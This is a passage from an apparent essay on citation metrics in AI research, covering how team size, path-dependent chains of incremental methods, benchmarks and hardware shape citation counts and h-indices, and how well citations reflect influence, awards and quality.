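In the 2004 journal data, citations from outside a field could raise its impact factor substantially. If all of a field's citations came from its own papers, multiplying the four parts that Althouse and colleagues measured would give its actual impact factor. For computer science, the product and the actual figure are both 0.63. For computer imaging, the product is 0.60 but the actual figure is 1.45, so its articles received about 2.4 times as many citations as the field's own reference lists can account for. The category contained only 31 journals, so it is weak evidence about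 today's vision conferences, but it suggests that image research was attracting outside citations well before deep learning.

### From papers to researchers

A researcher's h-index depends on how many papers they write and how often each is cited, so differences in output add to the effect of differences in citation rates. In a closed subfield, writing more papers doesn't lower the average number of citations per paper, because each extra paper adds its own reference list. If all the researchers split their work into twice as many papers with reference lists of the same length, each researcher would have twice as many citations and, by Hirsch's growth model, a higher h-index. In practice the gain may be smaller, since areas where researchers publish more tend to have lower citation rates.

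Co-authorship raises output in the same way, because each author counts the whole paper. Average team size has grown throughout AI. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports a rise in language processing from 2.53 authors per paper in 2000 to 4.32 in 2024. Rangarajan and Krishnan report that average team size at NeurIPS roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024. Li and colleagues found that it rose from 2.5 to 4.5 in general AI between 2000–2004 and 2020–2024, and from 3.1 to 5.1 in web and information retrieval, which had the largest teams in every period.

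Suppose each researcher does enough work for one whole paper a year, and every paper gains ten citations a year. With 2.5 authors per paper, each researcher's name appears on 2.5 papers a year, and Hirsch's model gives an h-index of 20 after ten years. With 4.5 authors per paper the h-index is 31, and with 5.1 it is 34. Larger teams could therefore have raised h-indices in general AI by about half in twenty years without anyone doing more research. Today's difference in team size between general AI and web and information retrieval changes the h-index by only about 9%, so co-authorship distorts comparisons between generations more than comparisons between these subfields.

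## How path-dependent incremental methods accumulate citations

Reference lists set a subfield's average citation rate, but they don't determine which papers get the citations. Much AI research consists of incremental methods, which researchers present as improvements on existing ones. Each new version cites the method it modifies, so a method that hundreds of researchers build on can collect citations for years. Early, partly accidental events may determine which method this is, an effect economists call path dependence.

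### What each new version has to cite

The transformer has one of the longest lines of successors in AI. Vaswani and colleagues designed it in 2017 for translation, with an encoder that reads the source text and a decoder that writes the translation. BERT, published in 2019, kept only the encoder and learned to fill in missing words. Sentence-BERT adapted BERT to compare whole sentences, and BART brought back the decoder. Other researchers applied the design beyond language. The vision transformer treats small patches of an image like words, the Swin Transformer saves computation by comparing patches only within small windows, and Informer forecasts long series of measurements.

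In the data of Li and colleagues, several of these successors are among the five most cited papers in their subfields: BERT, BART and Sentence-BERT in language, the Swin Transformer in computer vision, and Informer in general AI.

The author of yet another transformer variant will normally cite:

- the 2017 paper, because the new method is a change to its design
- the papers that introduced the benchmarks, because readers need to know which datasets and scores the author used
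- several recent rivals, because reviewers expect a table comparing their scores with the new one
- the software, such as PyTorch or the Transformers library from the company Hugging Face, whose paper is also among the five most cited in language processing.

Critics of a method also have to cite it. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues argued that simple linear models could forecast time series better than transformers, and they cited the transformer models they were criticising. Their paper reached 100 citations in 168 days, among the five fastest in general AI.

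### A chain of 200 successors

In a hypothetical line of methods, a founding paper has 200 successors that appear one after another. Each successor cites the founding paper and the five most recent successors before it. The founding paper gains 200 citations, while the 100th successor gains only five, from the 101st to the 105th.

If the line continues for another 200 papers, the first paper will have 400 citations and version 100 will still have five. The first paper's count depends on how long the line lasts, while a later version's count depends on how many recent methods each new paper compares against. If every paper also cites the same dataset and software library, the papers that introduced them will have as many citations as the first paper.

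Early citation velocity can hide this difference. If 50 successors appear each year, version 100 gains citations as fast as the founder for about five weeks, until it has received its five citations, and then gains no more. Real papers take months to write, which spreads the citations out, but a paper can still have a high early velocity only because it is the latest version that others are trying to improve on.

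The h-index also depends on how many recent versions researchers compare each new method with. When they compare it with five, no version in the chain has more than five citations, so someone who wrote 20 of them has an h-index of 5. If they compared it with ten, the same person could have an h-index of 10 without doing better work.

A line like this concentrates citations but doesn't create extra ones. The 201 papers cite one another 1,185 times, an average of 5.9 per paper, and that average would be the same if the citations were spread evenly. Path dependence can therefore raise a subfield's average only indirectly, for instance if benchmark comparisons lengthen reference lists or researchers in other subfields adopt the method.

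In practice, lines of research branch, and a successor can receive more citations than its predecessor. LightGCN, a 2020 method for recommending products, simplifies the 2019 method Neural Graph Collaborative Filtering. Li and colleagues count 2,456 citations for LightGCN and 1,962 for the earlier paper. LightGCN presumably has more because later authors found the simpler version a better starting point.

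### Why theorems have fewer successors

A theorem can leave later researchers much less to modify. Suppose a theorist proves that every algorithm for some problem needs at least n² steps, and a known algorithm already takes n² steps. Nobody can then publish an algorithm that improves on n², so no chain of improvements follows, and there are no benchmark scores to compare. If 20 later papers use the theorem in their own proofs, it has a tenth as many citations as the paper that started the earlier chain, even though the theorem fully answered its question.

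Some theoretical questions produce long lines of improvements. Since 1969, theorists have repeatedly lowered the known limit on the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices, and each new proof builds on earlier ones. But each improvement can take years and may need a new idea, whereas a researcher with a good code base can test several changes to a neural network in a week.

### Cumulative advantage in an urn

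In the chain, everyone builds on the same founder. When two methods compete for that position, the winner may depend on chance.

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have much will receive more. The historian Derek de Solla Price turned the idea into a mathematical model of citations in 1976 and called it cumulative advantage. In the simplest form of the model, a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the number it already has.

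Suppose two equally good methods, A and B, start with one citation each. Each new paper builds on one of them and cites it, with probability proportional to that method's citations so far. Mathematicians study this rule with an urn of coloured balls, in which each ball drawn is returned along with another of the same colour.

Methods A and B start with one citation each, so the first paper is equally likely to cite either. If it cites A, the count is 2 to 1, and the second paper cites A with probability 2/3. The chance that both papers cite A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both cite B is also 1/3, so the chance that each method gets one citation is 1/3 too. Every possible split remains equally likely as more papers are published. After 98 papers the methods have 100 citations between them, and A is equally likely to have 3, 50 or 97 of them.

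In 48 of the 99 possible splits, or about half the time, one of two equally good methods ends up with more than 75 of the 100 citations. If a fair coin toss decided each citation instead, a split that uneven would almost never happen.

The first few papers matter most. If A leads by 9 to 3 after ten papers, B has about a 3% chance of leading in the long run.

A small difference in quality has little effect on this. Suppose B is 10% better, so that each of its citations counts for 1.1 when the next author chooses. B eventually gets ahead, but when the two papers have 100 citations in total, A is still ahead about 40% of the time.

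In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur studied competing technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them, and described how a market can become locked in to one of them, even an inferior one. The urn above has weaker feedback, so the losing method keeps a share of new papers indefinitely. If authors instead choose in proportion to the square of each method's citations, a lead of 2 to 1 gives the leader a 4/5 chance of the next paper rather than 2/3. The chance that all 98 papers use the same method then rises from 2% to about 55%.

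*Loss of sustainability in scientific work* (2022) notes that, in real citation data, papers that are cited unusually quickly at first tend to keep gaining more citations than others. This is consistent with cumulative advantage, but better papers would show the same pattern without it, so the pattern alone can't establish how much luck matters.

### What keeps AI researchers with one method

Researchers choose a popular method partly because its popularity makes it easier to use, not just because it has many citations. This effect is closer to what Arthur described.

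Shared code is one reason researchers keep building on standard methods. Someone who modifies a transformer can download a working version and change a few lines, while someone with an unrelated design may have to write and debug everything. Tuned settings are another reason. Training a neural network involves many choices, such as how far to adjust it at each step, and hundreds of earlier papers have already found good values for the standard method. A new design with untested settings can lose a comparison that it would win after the same amount of tuning.

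Benchmarks add to this, because researchers need scores that others will recognise. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied how papers on 133 machine learning tasks used datasets. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. The median reached 0.60 in 2020, close to the World Bank's 0.63 for income in South Africa, the most unequal country on its list. The coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015, after adjusting for the size and age of each task.

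Koch and colleagues found that datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the dataset uses they recorded. The trend towards concentration was weaker in language processing, where researchers also borrowed fewer datasets from other tasks. In the median vision task, about 72% of the papers using datasets relied on borrowed ones, compared with 27% in language processing. A vision dataset can therefore collect citations from papers on many other tasks.

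*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found a similar concentration. The most popular 5% of vision datasets and 10% of language datasets were used in as many papers as all the other datasets in their areas combined.

Koch and colleagues suggest that a Matthew effect favours successful benchmarks and the elite institutions that create them. They also give good reasons for some concentration on a few benchmarks. A community needs to test a benchmark thoroughly before trusting it, and large datasets are expensive to build. Shared datasets also let researchers with little money take part.

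*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Its main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications involved. Graphics chips, designed for video games and animation, handled them well. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

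Software had a similar influence. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited systems built from logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write.

Hooker argues that specialised chips now make unusual ideas more expensive to pursue. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have many users. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that speed up standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in several steps and may be at a disadvantage because chip designers have optimised for transformers.

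Researchers can partly counter this path dependence. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for hardware that is still in development, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it.

### Entrenchment in large fields

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) provides the best large-scale evidence that leading papers become entrenched. Chu and Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, across 241 subjects, and compared years when a field published few papers with years when it published many.

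In electrical and electronic engineering, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the bottom half fell from 44% to about 20%.

The most cited papers changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between consecutive years' rankings of the 50 most cited papers was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. In the largest fields, the top papers kept receiving as many citations each year as the year before, while yearly citations to papers just outside the top 1% fell by about 17% a year.

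Chu and Evans suggest that researchers who face too many new papers fall back on well-known ones. Authors then relate their work to those papers so that reviewers can quickly see where it fits, and the well-known papers gain more citations.

One of their findings doesn't fit the urn model. In small fields, papers that reached the top 0.1% typically took about nine years to do so, as one would expect if citations accumulated gradually, but in the largest fields they took less than a year. A new paper in a large field therefore seems to need a sudden burst of attention to get there, which in AI might come from a record score on a famous benchmark.

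Field size may not be the cause. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, consider whether young fields try many approaches, settle on a fruitful one, and then grow because of it. They found that size had an effect beyond that of time passing, but they could not rule out other explanations. AI was one of their ten largest subjects, though their data end before most of the growth in deep learning.

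The earlier study *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008) found the opposite trend. In the natural sciences and engineering, 28% of papers accounted for 80% of the citations in 2005, up from 23% in 1990, so citations had become more evenly spread. The two results may be compatible, because the earlier study counted citations in the first two years after publication, while Chu and Evans counted each year's citations to papers of any age. Fewer new papers may go uncited even as highly cited older papers become harder to displace.

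### Are disruptive papers cited less?

If lock-in is strong, papers that break with an established line should struggle to gain citations. Researchers have tested this with the disruption index, which measures whether later authors cite a paper instead of the work it builds on or alongside it. The formula is

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

where i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only its references. A score of 1 means that the paper has completely replaced its sources, and a negative score means that later authors mostly cite it together with them.

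Chu and Evans found that the share of papers with a positive disruption score was 49% in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year, 27% in those publishing 10,000 and 13% in those publishing 100,000. This could mean large fields produce mostly incremental work.

Li, Livan and Righi (2023), in *Breaking down the relationship between academic impact and scientific disruption*, found that highly disruptive papers in computer science and physics had more citations than average, but the most cited papers were not especially disruptive. Both results also held within individual careers, so a researcher's most cited paper is usually not their most disruptive one. *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact* (2023) reports that citations to disruptive papers have fallen over time, so their advantage may be shrinking.

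The index has serious faults, as the chain of 200 successors shows. Five later papers cite both version 100 and the founder, and another 95 cite the founder but not version 100. Version 100 therefore scores (0 − 5) / 100 = −0.05. Now suppose that papers after version 100 stop citing the founder because it is so well known. Versions 101 to 104 still cite version 100 and at least one of its references, but version 105 cites version 100 and none of its references. The score becomes (1 − 4) / 5 = −0.6, although version 100 is unchanged.

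Longer reference lists also tend to lower the score, because a paper with 60 references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them than a paper with 11. Reference lists have grown along with AI, so part of any decline in disruption scores may come from citing habits. Missing data raises the score, because a paper whose references are missing from the database gets a score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. This is a serious problem in OpenAlex, which has many gaps. These problems make the index weak evidence about whether AI research has become more incremental.

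### Citations within computer vision

Li and colleagues offer path dependence as an explanation for vision's high citation counts. They found that vision papers cite one another 5.3 times as often as they would if citations were random. Vision accounts for 27% of the papers in their data, so random citing would put about 7% of all citations between two vision papers. The ratio of 5.3 implies a real share of about 39%.

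They suggest that computer vision follows a stable technical path, in which researchers keep improving existing designs. This would make new methods easier to compare, understand and reuse, so citations would build up quickly. They also suggest that standard benchmarks let vision researchers reproduce and extend one another's work sooner.

These are conjectures, because Li and colleagues didn't measure which papers modify which methods. Vision papers would cite one another often even without a dominant method, because they are all about images. Li and colleagues attribute the ratio of 4.6 within language processing to work on transformers, but they classify the original transformer paper under machine learning. When a language paper cites it, the citation counts as one between subfields and doesn't raise the ratio within language processing. Such citations might help explain why the ratio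 for language papers citing machine learning rose from 0.6 to 1.1.

Li and colleagues attribute vision's high citation counts to incremental improvements, but suggest that top citation counts grew little in web and information retrieval because researchers there were refining established frameworks. Incremental work can't explain both results unless the fields also differ in some other way, such as how many people outside each field use its methods.

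A better test would group papers by the design they modify and compare citations in long series of modifications with those in short ones. If path dependence explains computer vision's citation lead, most of the field's extra citations should go to the papers that started a few long series and to the benchmarks and tools used in them.

### When a new paradigm ends a line

Lock-in can end abruptly. After AlexNet's success in 2012, vision researchers abandoned many of the methods they had spent years refining, and BERT had a similar effect on language processing. In the chain, this would be like having no successors after version 200. The founding paper would keep its 200 citations but gain few new ones, so its citation velocity would fall while its author's h-index stayed the same.

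Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied how this change affected researchers. They followed 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012, and scored how similar each person's new papers were to their earlier ones from 0 to 100. They also ranked each paper by citations against other papers from the same conference and year.

After 2012, researchers whose work was ten points more similar to their earlier work ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower. The penalty was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. About a fifth of it came from their topics becoming less popular. The effect is modest. When Bao and colleagues compared 926 matched pairs of researchers, the difference was about one percentile point and could have been due to chance.

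Researchers whose work stayed closer to their earlier research also published more, by about 0.28 papers a year for every ten points of similarity. When Bao and colleagues multiplied each person's output by its citation rank, the result still rose with similarity. Continuing an old line of research may therefore not have hurt anyone's h-index much, since the index depends on output as well as citations.

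Benchmarks seem to have helped deep learning displace older methods. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that many of his colleagues looked down on deep learning until it achieved striking results on ImageNet, a benchmark they already trusted. He thinks acceptance could have taken many more years without such benchmarks.

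Koch and Peterson are more critical, according to the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). They partly blame the rapid decline of methods such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks around 2014 on benchmarks that reward accuracy above everything else. Deep learning does well on these benchmarks because larger models and more data reliably raise its scores. They argue that improving a proven method is the safest choice when publication depends on a record score. Both views could be right, since a benchmark that helps a new method replace an old one can later make the new method harder to replace.

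### Telling quality from early luck

The simplest explanation for a method's dominance is that it works better. Incremental improvements can also add up to major progress. Hooker describes how ImageNet scores jumped in 2011, 2012 and 2015 as researchers extended earlier designs into deeper networks. Residual connections, which let information skip layers and made the deepest of these networks trainable, are now a standard part of the transformer, so citations to such work reflect real use.

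Citation counts can't separate quality from luck, because in the urn model one of two equally good methods often becomes dominant. Benchmark scores are better evidence but can also mislead. *Position* (2026) cites research showing that the winning method often depends on the choice of test set, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement. A method could therefore take an early lead through a lucky run on a favourable dataset.

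A fairer comparison would give the standard method and a neglected rival the same amount of tuning, run each many times, and test them on new datasets. If the standard method still won clearly, quality would be the likelier explanation. The comparison should measure both the number of calculations and the running time, because a rival that needs few calculations but runs slowly may be poorly suited to the hardware.

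Changes in hardware provide natural experiments. Neural networks succeeded once graphics chips became available, which suggests that their earlier neglect was partly bad luck. But people remember this case because the method succeeded, and a fair study would also have to include old ideas that failed again on better machines. Hooker acknowledges how hard it is to know whether any particular idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

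Researchers could also compare methods that had similar scores when they came out but differed in some accidental way, such as which one a popular software library added first. If that method went on to get far more citations, convenience would probably explain much of its lead. The study would have to check that the library's developers hadn't picked it because it was more promising.

If several communities independently chose the same method, that would be strong evidence of its quality. If five subfields each chose at random between two equally good methods, all five would pick the same one only one time in 16. The spread of transformers through language, vision and time-series forecasting counts in their favour, but less strongly, because these choices weren't independent. Vision researchers had already seen transformers succeed in language and could borrow the code.

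## How well citations track influence

A paper influences later research when other researchers do something differently because of it, such as adopting its method or abandoning an idea it refuted. Citation counts are usually used to measure this influence, although luck and cumulative advantage also affect them. Committees often treat them as a sign of quality, recognition or practical use too, each of which can differ from influence. For example, a sound and original proof may influence nobody because few people work on the problem, and thousands of engineers may rely on a program whose authors never win a prize.

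### Awards and the h-index

Awards offer a way to test whether the h-index tracks recognition, because experts usually decide who gets them. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, studied 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of four fields: biology, computer science, economics and physics. They collected citations separately from Scopus and Google Scholar, and matched the researchers to 1,848 awards, including Nobel Prizes, the Turing Award and memberships of national academies. About three quarters of the researchers had none of these awards.

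Koltun and Hafner compared researchers' h-indexes with their numbers of awards using Kendall's τ. It is 1 if the two measures rank every pair of researchers in the same order, −1 if they rank every pair in opposite orders, and 0 if agreements and disagreements cancel out. Among physicists in Scopus, τ fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019, so by 2019 physicists with a higher h-index no longer tended to have more awards.

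A change in authorship probably explains why the h-index has lost much of its link to awards. The physicists in Koltun and Hafner's sample averaged 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019, because some large experiments list every member on every paper. But the h-index also lost much of its link to awards among researchers who averaged 100 or fewer co-authors, so growth in ordinary teams seems to matter too.

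Their remedy is fractional counting, which divides the credit for each citation among the cited paper's authors. They recommend an index called h-frac, which Leo Egghe proposed in a theoretical paper in 2008. A researcher's h-frac is their h-index calculated after dividing each paper's citations by its number of authors. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical researcher with seven papers.

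| Paper | Citations | Authors | Citations per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 3 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| E | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| F | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| G | 8 | 1 | 8 |

All seven papers have at least 7 citations, so the h-index is 7. In descending order, the citations per author are 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Only four papers have at least 5 citations per author, so h-frac is 4. Those four include paper G, the least cited, but not paper A, the most cited.

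Fractional counting reduces the reward for sharing authorship without removing it. In the earlier example, five researchers who each wrote one paper a year alone had an h-index of 9 after ten years, and putting all five names on every paper raised it to 33. Their h-frac for the shared papers would be 14, still above 9. Each researcher would get two citations a year on each of five papers instead of ten on one, and Hirsch's formula gives a higher value when credit is spread over more papers.

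Across all four fields and both databases, the average τ for the h-index fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019, while the average for h-frac rose from 0.28 to 0.32. The h-frac was also better at predicting awards five years ahead. In computer science, though, its τ in 2019 was only slightly higher than that of the h-index.

| Measure | Physics, Scopus | Computer science, Scopus | Computer science, Google Scholar |
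|---|---|---|---|
| h-index | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| h-frac | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Total citations | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Total citations, divided among authors | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Average citations per paper | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Koltun and Hafner write that fractional measures, which divide citations among authors, consistently beat the ordinary ones. In computer science, however, the fractional g-index had a lower τ than the ordinary g-index in Google Scholar (0.20 versus 0.23).

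The study also reports a statistic that ignores ties and is easier to interpret. Among pairs of computer scientists who differ in both h-index and number of awards, the one with more awards has the higher h-index about 74% of the time in the Google Scholar data. For h-frac, the figure is about 76%.

These figures probably understate how well the h-index separates ordinary researchers from leading ones, because everyone in the sample was already highly cited. The sample also mixes subfields, which weakens the correlation even if the h-index works well within each one. For example, a prize-winning theorist can easily have a lower h-index than a vision researcher with no prizes.

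The awards are also an imperfect standard. Only 16 of the 267 awards to computer scientists were specific to computing (nine Turing Awards and seven ACM Prizes in Computing). The rest came from general American bodies such as the National Academy of Engineering, so researchers outside the United States had fewer chances to win one. Award committees may also look at citations, in which case the h-index would predict awards partly because citations influenced them.

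H-frac, which divides a paper's citations equally among its authors, might discourage collaboration. If universities adopted it, adding a sixth author to a paper with 30 citations would cut each person's share from 6 to 5, which gives the first five a reason to leave out someone who made a small contribution. Koltun and Hafner reply that some of the physicists with the highest h-frac collaborate a lot, such as Albert-László Barabási, whose papers average 5.6 authors, but those physicists were not working under a system that rewarded h-frac. Equal shares also give a student who did most of the work the same credit as a colleague who helped for a day.

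Borji (2025), in *How good is the h-index?*, shares Hirsch's concern that the index undervalues people known for one or two great works. He gives Google Scholar h-indices of 45 for Alan Turing and 13 for John Nash, compared with those of the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio (241), Geoffrey Hinton (188) and Yann LeCun (154), but warns that the figures may be inaccurate. They are good evidence against using the h-index to compare people from different eras, since Turing published far fewer papers in a much smaller field, but weaker evidence against using it to compare contemporaries, since Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award.

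Borji also asked LinkedIn users to choose between three imaginary researchers with h-indices of 100, 10 and 1. Half of the 83 voters chose the one with an h-index of 10, who had fewer papers than the first but more citations per paper. Because the poll was informal and the voters were volunteers, it shows little more than that some people dislike long lists of lightly cited papers. Borji suggests training a machine learning model to imitate human rankings of researchers, though it would presumably also learn the judges' biases.

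### Why authors cite

Authors cite some papers because those papers shaped the project, and others to provide background or satisfy reviewers. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) reports an email survey that asked corresponding authors on 2015 papers which of these reasons applied to two of their references. The results cover 17,154 citations by 9,380 authors in 15 fields, including telecommunications and electrical engineering but not computer science.

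The citing researchers said that 54% of the citations reflected little or no influence on their research choices. Only 17.6% reflected a major influence, meaning that the cited paper motivated the whole project or affected a core part of it, such as the choice of method.

The survey suggests that citations of highly cited papers are more likely to reflect a major influence, although some earlier critics suspected that authors cite famous papers mainly for show. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimate that a citation has a 6.2% chance of reflecting a major influence if the cited paper has one citation, 15.6% if it has 1,000 and 20.6% if it has 10,000. These estimates come from a statistical model and are low compared with the raw average of 17.6%, so their ratios are more informative than their levels.

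In many fields, the amount of influence each citation reflected differed little among papers with up to about 100 citations, which are probably the great majority. Teplitskiy and colleagues consider the citation count a reasonable proxy for the influence of those papers, but argue that it understates the influence of the most famous papers. This is a problem for the h-index, which ignores most citations to such famous papers.

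The survey also asked authors to rate the quality of each reference against other papers in its field, on a percentile scale where 50 is typical. Among authors who did not see citation counts, papers in the more cited half of their field scored only 4.7 points higher for overall quality than papers in the less cited half, and 3.1 points higher for validity. Individual ratings typically varied by about 17 points. The true gap may be larger, since the authors rated only papers they had thought worth citing.

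Teplitskiy and colleagues showed a random 15% of the authors the citation counts. Seeing the counts lowered ratings of overall quality by 2.9 points for the less cited half of papers and barely changed them for the more cited half. A low count can therefore damage a paper's reputation even among people who have already cited it. The effect was modest, and Teplitskiy and colleagues suspect that real differences in quality matter more.

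Surveys like this are too slow for everyday use, so Semantic Scholar relies on a machine learning model to identify "Highly Influential Citations". According to its page *Our Product*, the model uses the number of times a paper cites a source and the text around each citation. For example, a citation is more likely to count if the paper uses the source's method throughout and mentions the source eight times than if it mentions it once in a list of related work.

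Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told Communications of the ACM in 2016 that of 700 papers citing a given paper, perhaps 20 are really influenced by it. He called many of the others "throwaway citations", included for completeness. His figure was a rough illustration, and he also said that the model often cuts the number by a factor of ten or more, which would leave 70 or fewer. The survey's 17.6% would leave about 120, though it covered other fields and defined influence differently.

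The institute's researchers had tested an early classifier of this kind in 2015 on about 450 hand-labelled citations. It found 90% of the important citations, and 65% of those it flagged were important. That 65% would fall where important citations are rarer. Suppose they made up 15% of the test set but only 20 of the 700 citations in Etzioni's example. With the same error rates, the classifier would flag about 76 of the 700, and only 18 of those would be important.

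Later models do better. *Deep Context of Citations Using Machine Learning Models in Scholarly Full-text Articles* reports an 11.25% improvement over the 2015 classifier on a measure that combines missed citations with false alarms. But readers cannot always tell what influenced a text's author, so a classifier could match readers' labels perfectly and still miss some influence.

### Following a paper's language

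Influence can also show up in the words that later authors use. Gerow, Hu and colleagues measured this in *Measuring discursive influence across scholarship* (2018) with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Their version lets the words in each topic change over time. A paper has high "discursive influence" if the vocabulary of its topics later shifts towards the words it used, whether or not anyone cites it.

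The scores correlated only weakly with citation counts, with coefficients of at most 0.28 in computational linguistics, at most 0.32 in physics and less than 0.17 in JSTOR, a large archive of journals from many fields.

Some of the disagreement comes from useful work that doesn't change how people write, and for this work the citation count is the better guide to influence. The most cited paper in the computational linguistics collection introduced the Penn Treebank, a set of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure. Researchers used the data to build better parsers, but the paper offered few new concepts to write about. A 1939 paper on marking turtles for later identification has also had many citations but little effect on vocabulary.

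Critical papers are another example. Of the comments and replies in the physics collection, 54% had above-median citations but below-median discursive influence, and only 6% had the reverse. A successful refutation may influence a field by ending a line of research, but it gives later authors no new terms to adopt.

Some papers influence the language of later work more than their citations suggest. Gerow and colleagues found that physicists who stayed with a narrow set of topics tended to have more citations, while those who moved between topics tended to have more of this "discursive influence". Papers that researchers recognised late also had more discursive influence. A citation count may therefore understate the influence of someone who brings an idea from one subfield to another and then moves on.

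This measure isn't independent of prestige, because the model estimates each paper's score partly from its authors, institutions and journal. In computational linguistics, adding this information raised the correlation with citations from 0.22 to 0.28. Some of that gain could come from famous authors receiving more citations rather than from a better measurement of influence.

In *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence* (2022), Soni, Bamman and Eisenstein looked for words that changed meaning in 36,645 language-processing papers from 1990 to 2019. Around 2015, for example, "attention" came to mean a component of neural networks. They used BERT, which represents a word differently depending on its context, to find about 2,900 such changes and to separate old uses from new ones.

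They then estimated how much each paper contributed to the spread of the new meanings. For a word w, the expected number of new-sense uses at time t is

λ(t, w) = c + Σ αᵢ κ(t − tᵢ)

where c is the number expected without any influence from earlier papers, αᵢ is the influence of the paper containing the i-th earlier use, and κ makes that influence fade with time. Suppose c is 2 and two recent papers have used the new sense, one with an α of 6 and the other with an α of 0.5. Ignoring the fading, the model expects 8.5 uses. Soni and colleagues worked backwards from the actual numbers of uses to find the values of α that fitted best across all the words.

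Papers in the top tenth for this kind of influence in their first two years received three times as many citations over the next three years as papers in the bottom half. That ratio fell to about 1.2 when Soni and colleagues accounted for early citations, topic and the spread of newly popular words. Adding the influence scores to a prediction model cut its error by less than 2%.

The language measure may still be useful, mainly because it might detect influence that never produces citations. Testing it against later citations can't show whether it does.

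A more serious weakness is that the model covers only papers in the ACL Anthology and attributes every change in language to one of them. One of the main early papers on attention appeared at ICLR, which is outside the Anthology. Soni and colleagues warn that in such cases the credit may go to "fast followers", the first authors in the Anthology to adopt an idea from elsewhere.

### Authors ranking their own papers

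Authors know their own papers well, but they have a reason to exaggerate their quality. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, avoided this problem by asking people with several submissions to ICML 2023 to rank them against one another by quality. 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 submissions just after the deadline and before any reviews. The researchers later found usable citation data for 1,527 of these papers, ranked by 797 authors, and counted the citations each paper gained in the 16 months from July 2023.

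| Citations in 16 months | Author's top-ranked paper | Author's lowest-ranked paper |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers, mean | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Accepted papers, median | 8 | 6 |
| Rejected papers, mean | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Rejected papers, median | 3 | 2 |

On average, the papers that authors ranked first had twice as many citations as those they ranked last. The medians are much closer, so most of the difference comes from a few very highly cited papers. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were the first choice of at least one author. That is well above chance, because at most about half of all the papers can have been anyone's first choice. Authors also made bad misjudgements, and five of the 22 were the last choice of at least one author.

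Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do. Among accepted papers, each author's highest-scored paper in final reviews averaged 25.6 citations and the lowest-scored averaged 17.6. This gap was smaller than the one for self-rankings and was not statistically significant. But the comparison between self-rankings and review scores depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first although reviewers scored it below their other submissions. If that paper counts once among the 280 authors in the comparison, leaving it out reduces the gap for self-rankings to about 10 citations and increases the gap for review scores to about 11.

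The evidence is stronger for rejected papers, where citations barely varied with review scores but varied widely with self-rankings. Reviewers are also inconsistent. Su and colleagues cite a NeurIPS 2021 experiment that found a second set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Authors might promote their favourite papers more, which would make the rankings partly self-fulfilling. Su and colleagues found the same pattern after removing self-citations, and authors had posted their top-ranked and lowest-ranked papers on arXiv at about the same time. The gap also appeared within two months of the conference, too soon for publicity there to have led to many new papers citing the work. Earlier publicity could still have contributed, because more than a quarter of the submissions were on arXiv before the deadline, so some authors may already have known which of their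 papers were attracting attention.

The experiment also included a rough measure of practical use, the number of GitHub stars on a paper's code. Accepted papers that authors ranked first averaged 755 stars, compared with 347 for those they ranked last. The papers that authors thought were their best therefore tended to have both more citations and more practical use, at least among the minority of submissions whose code the researchers could find.

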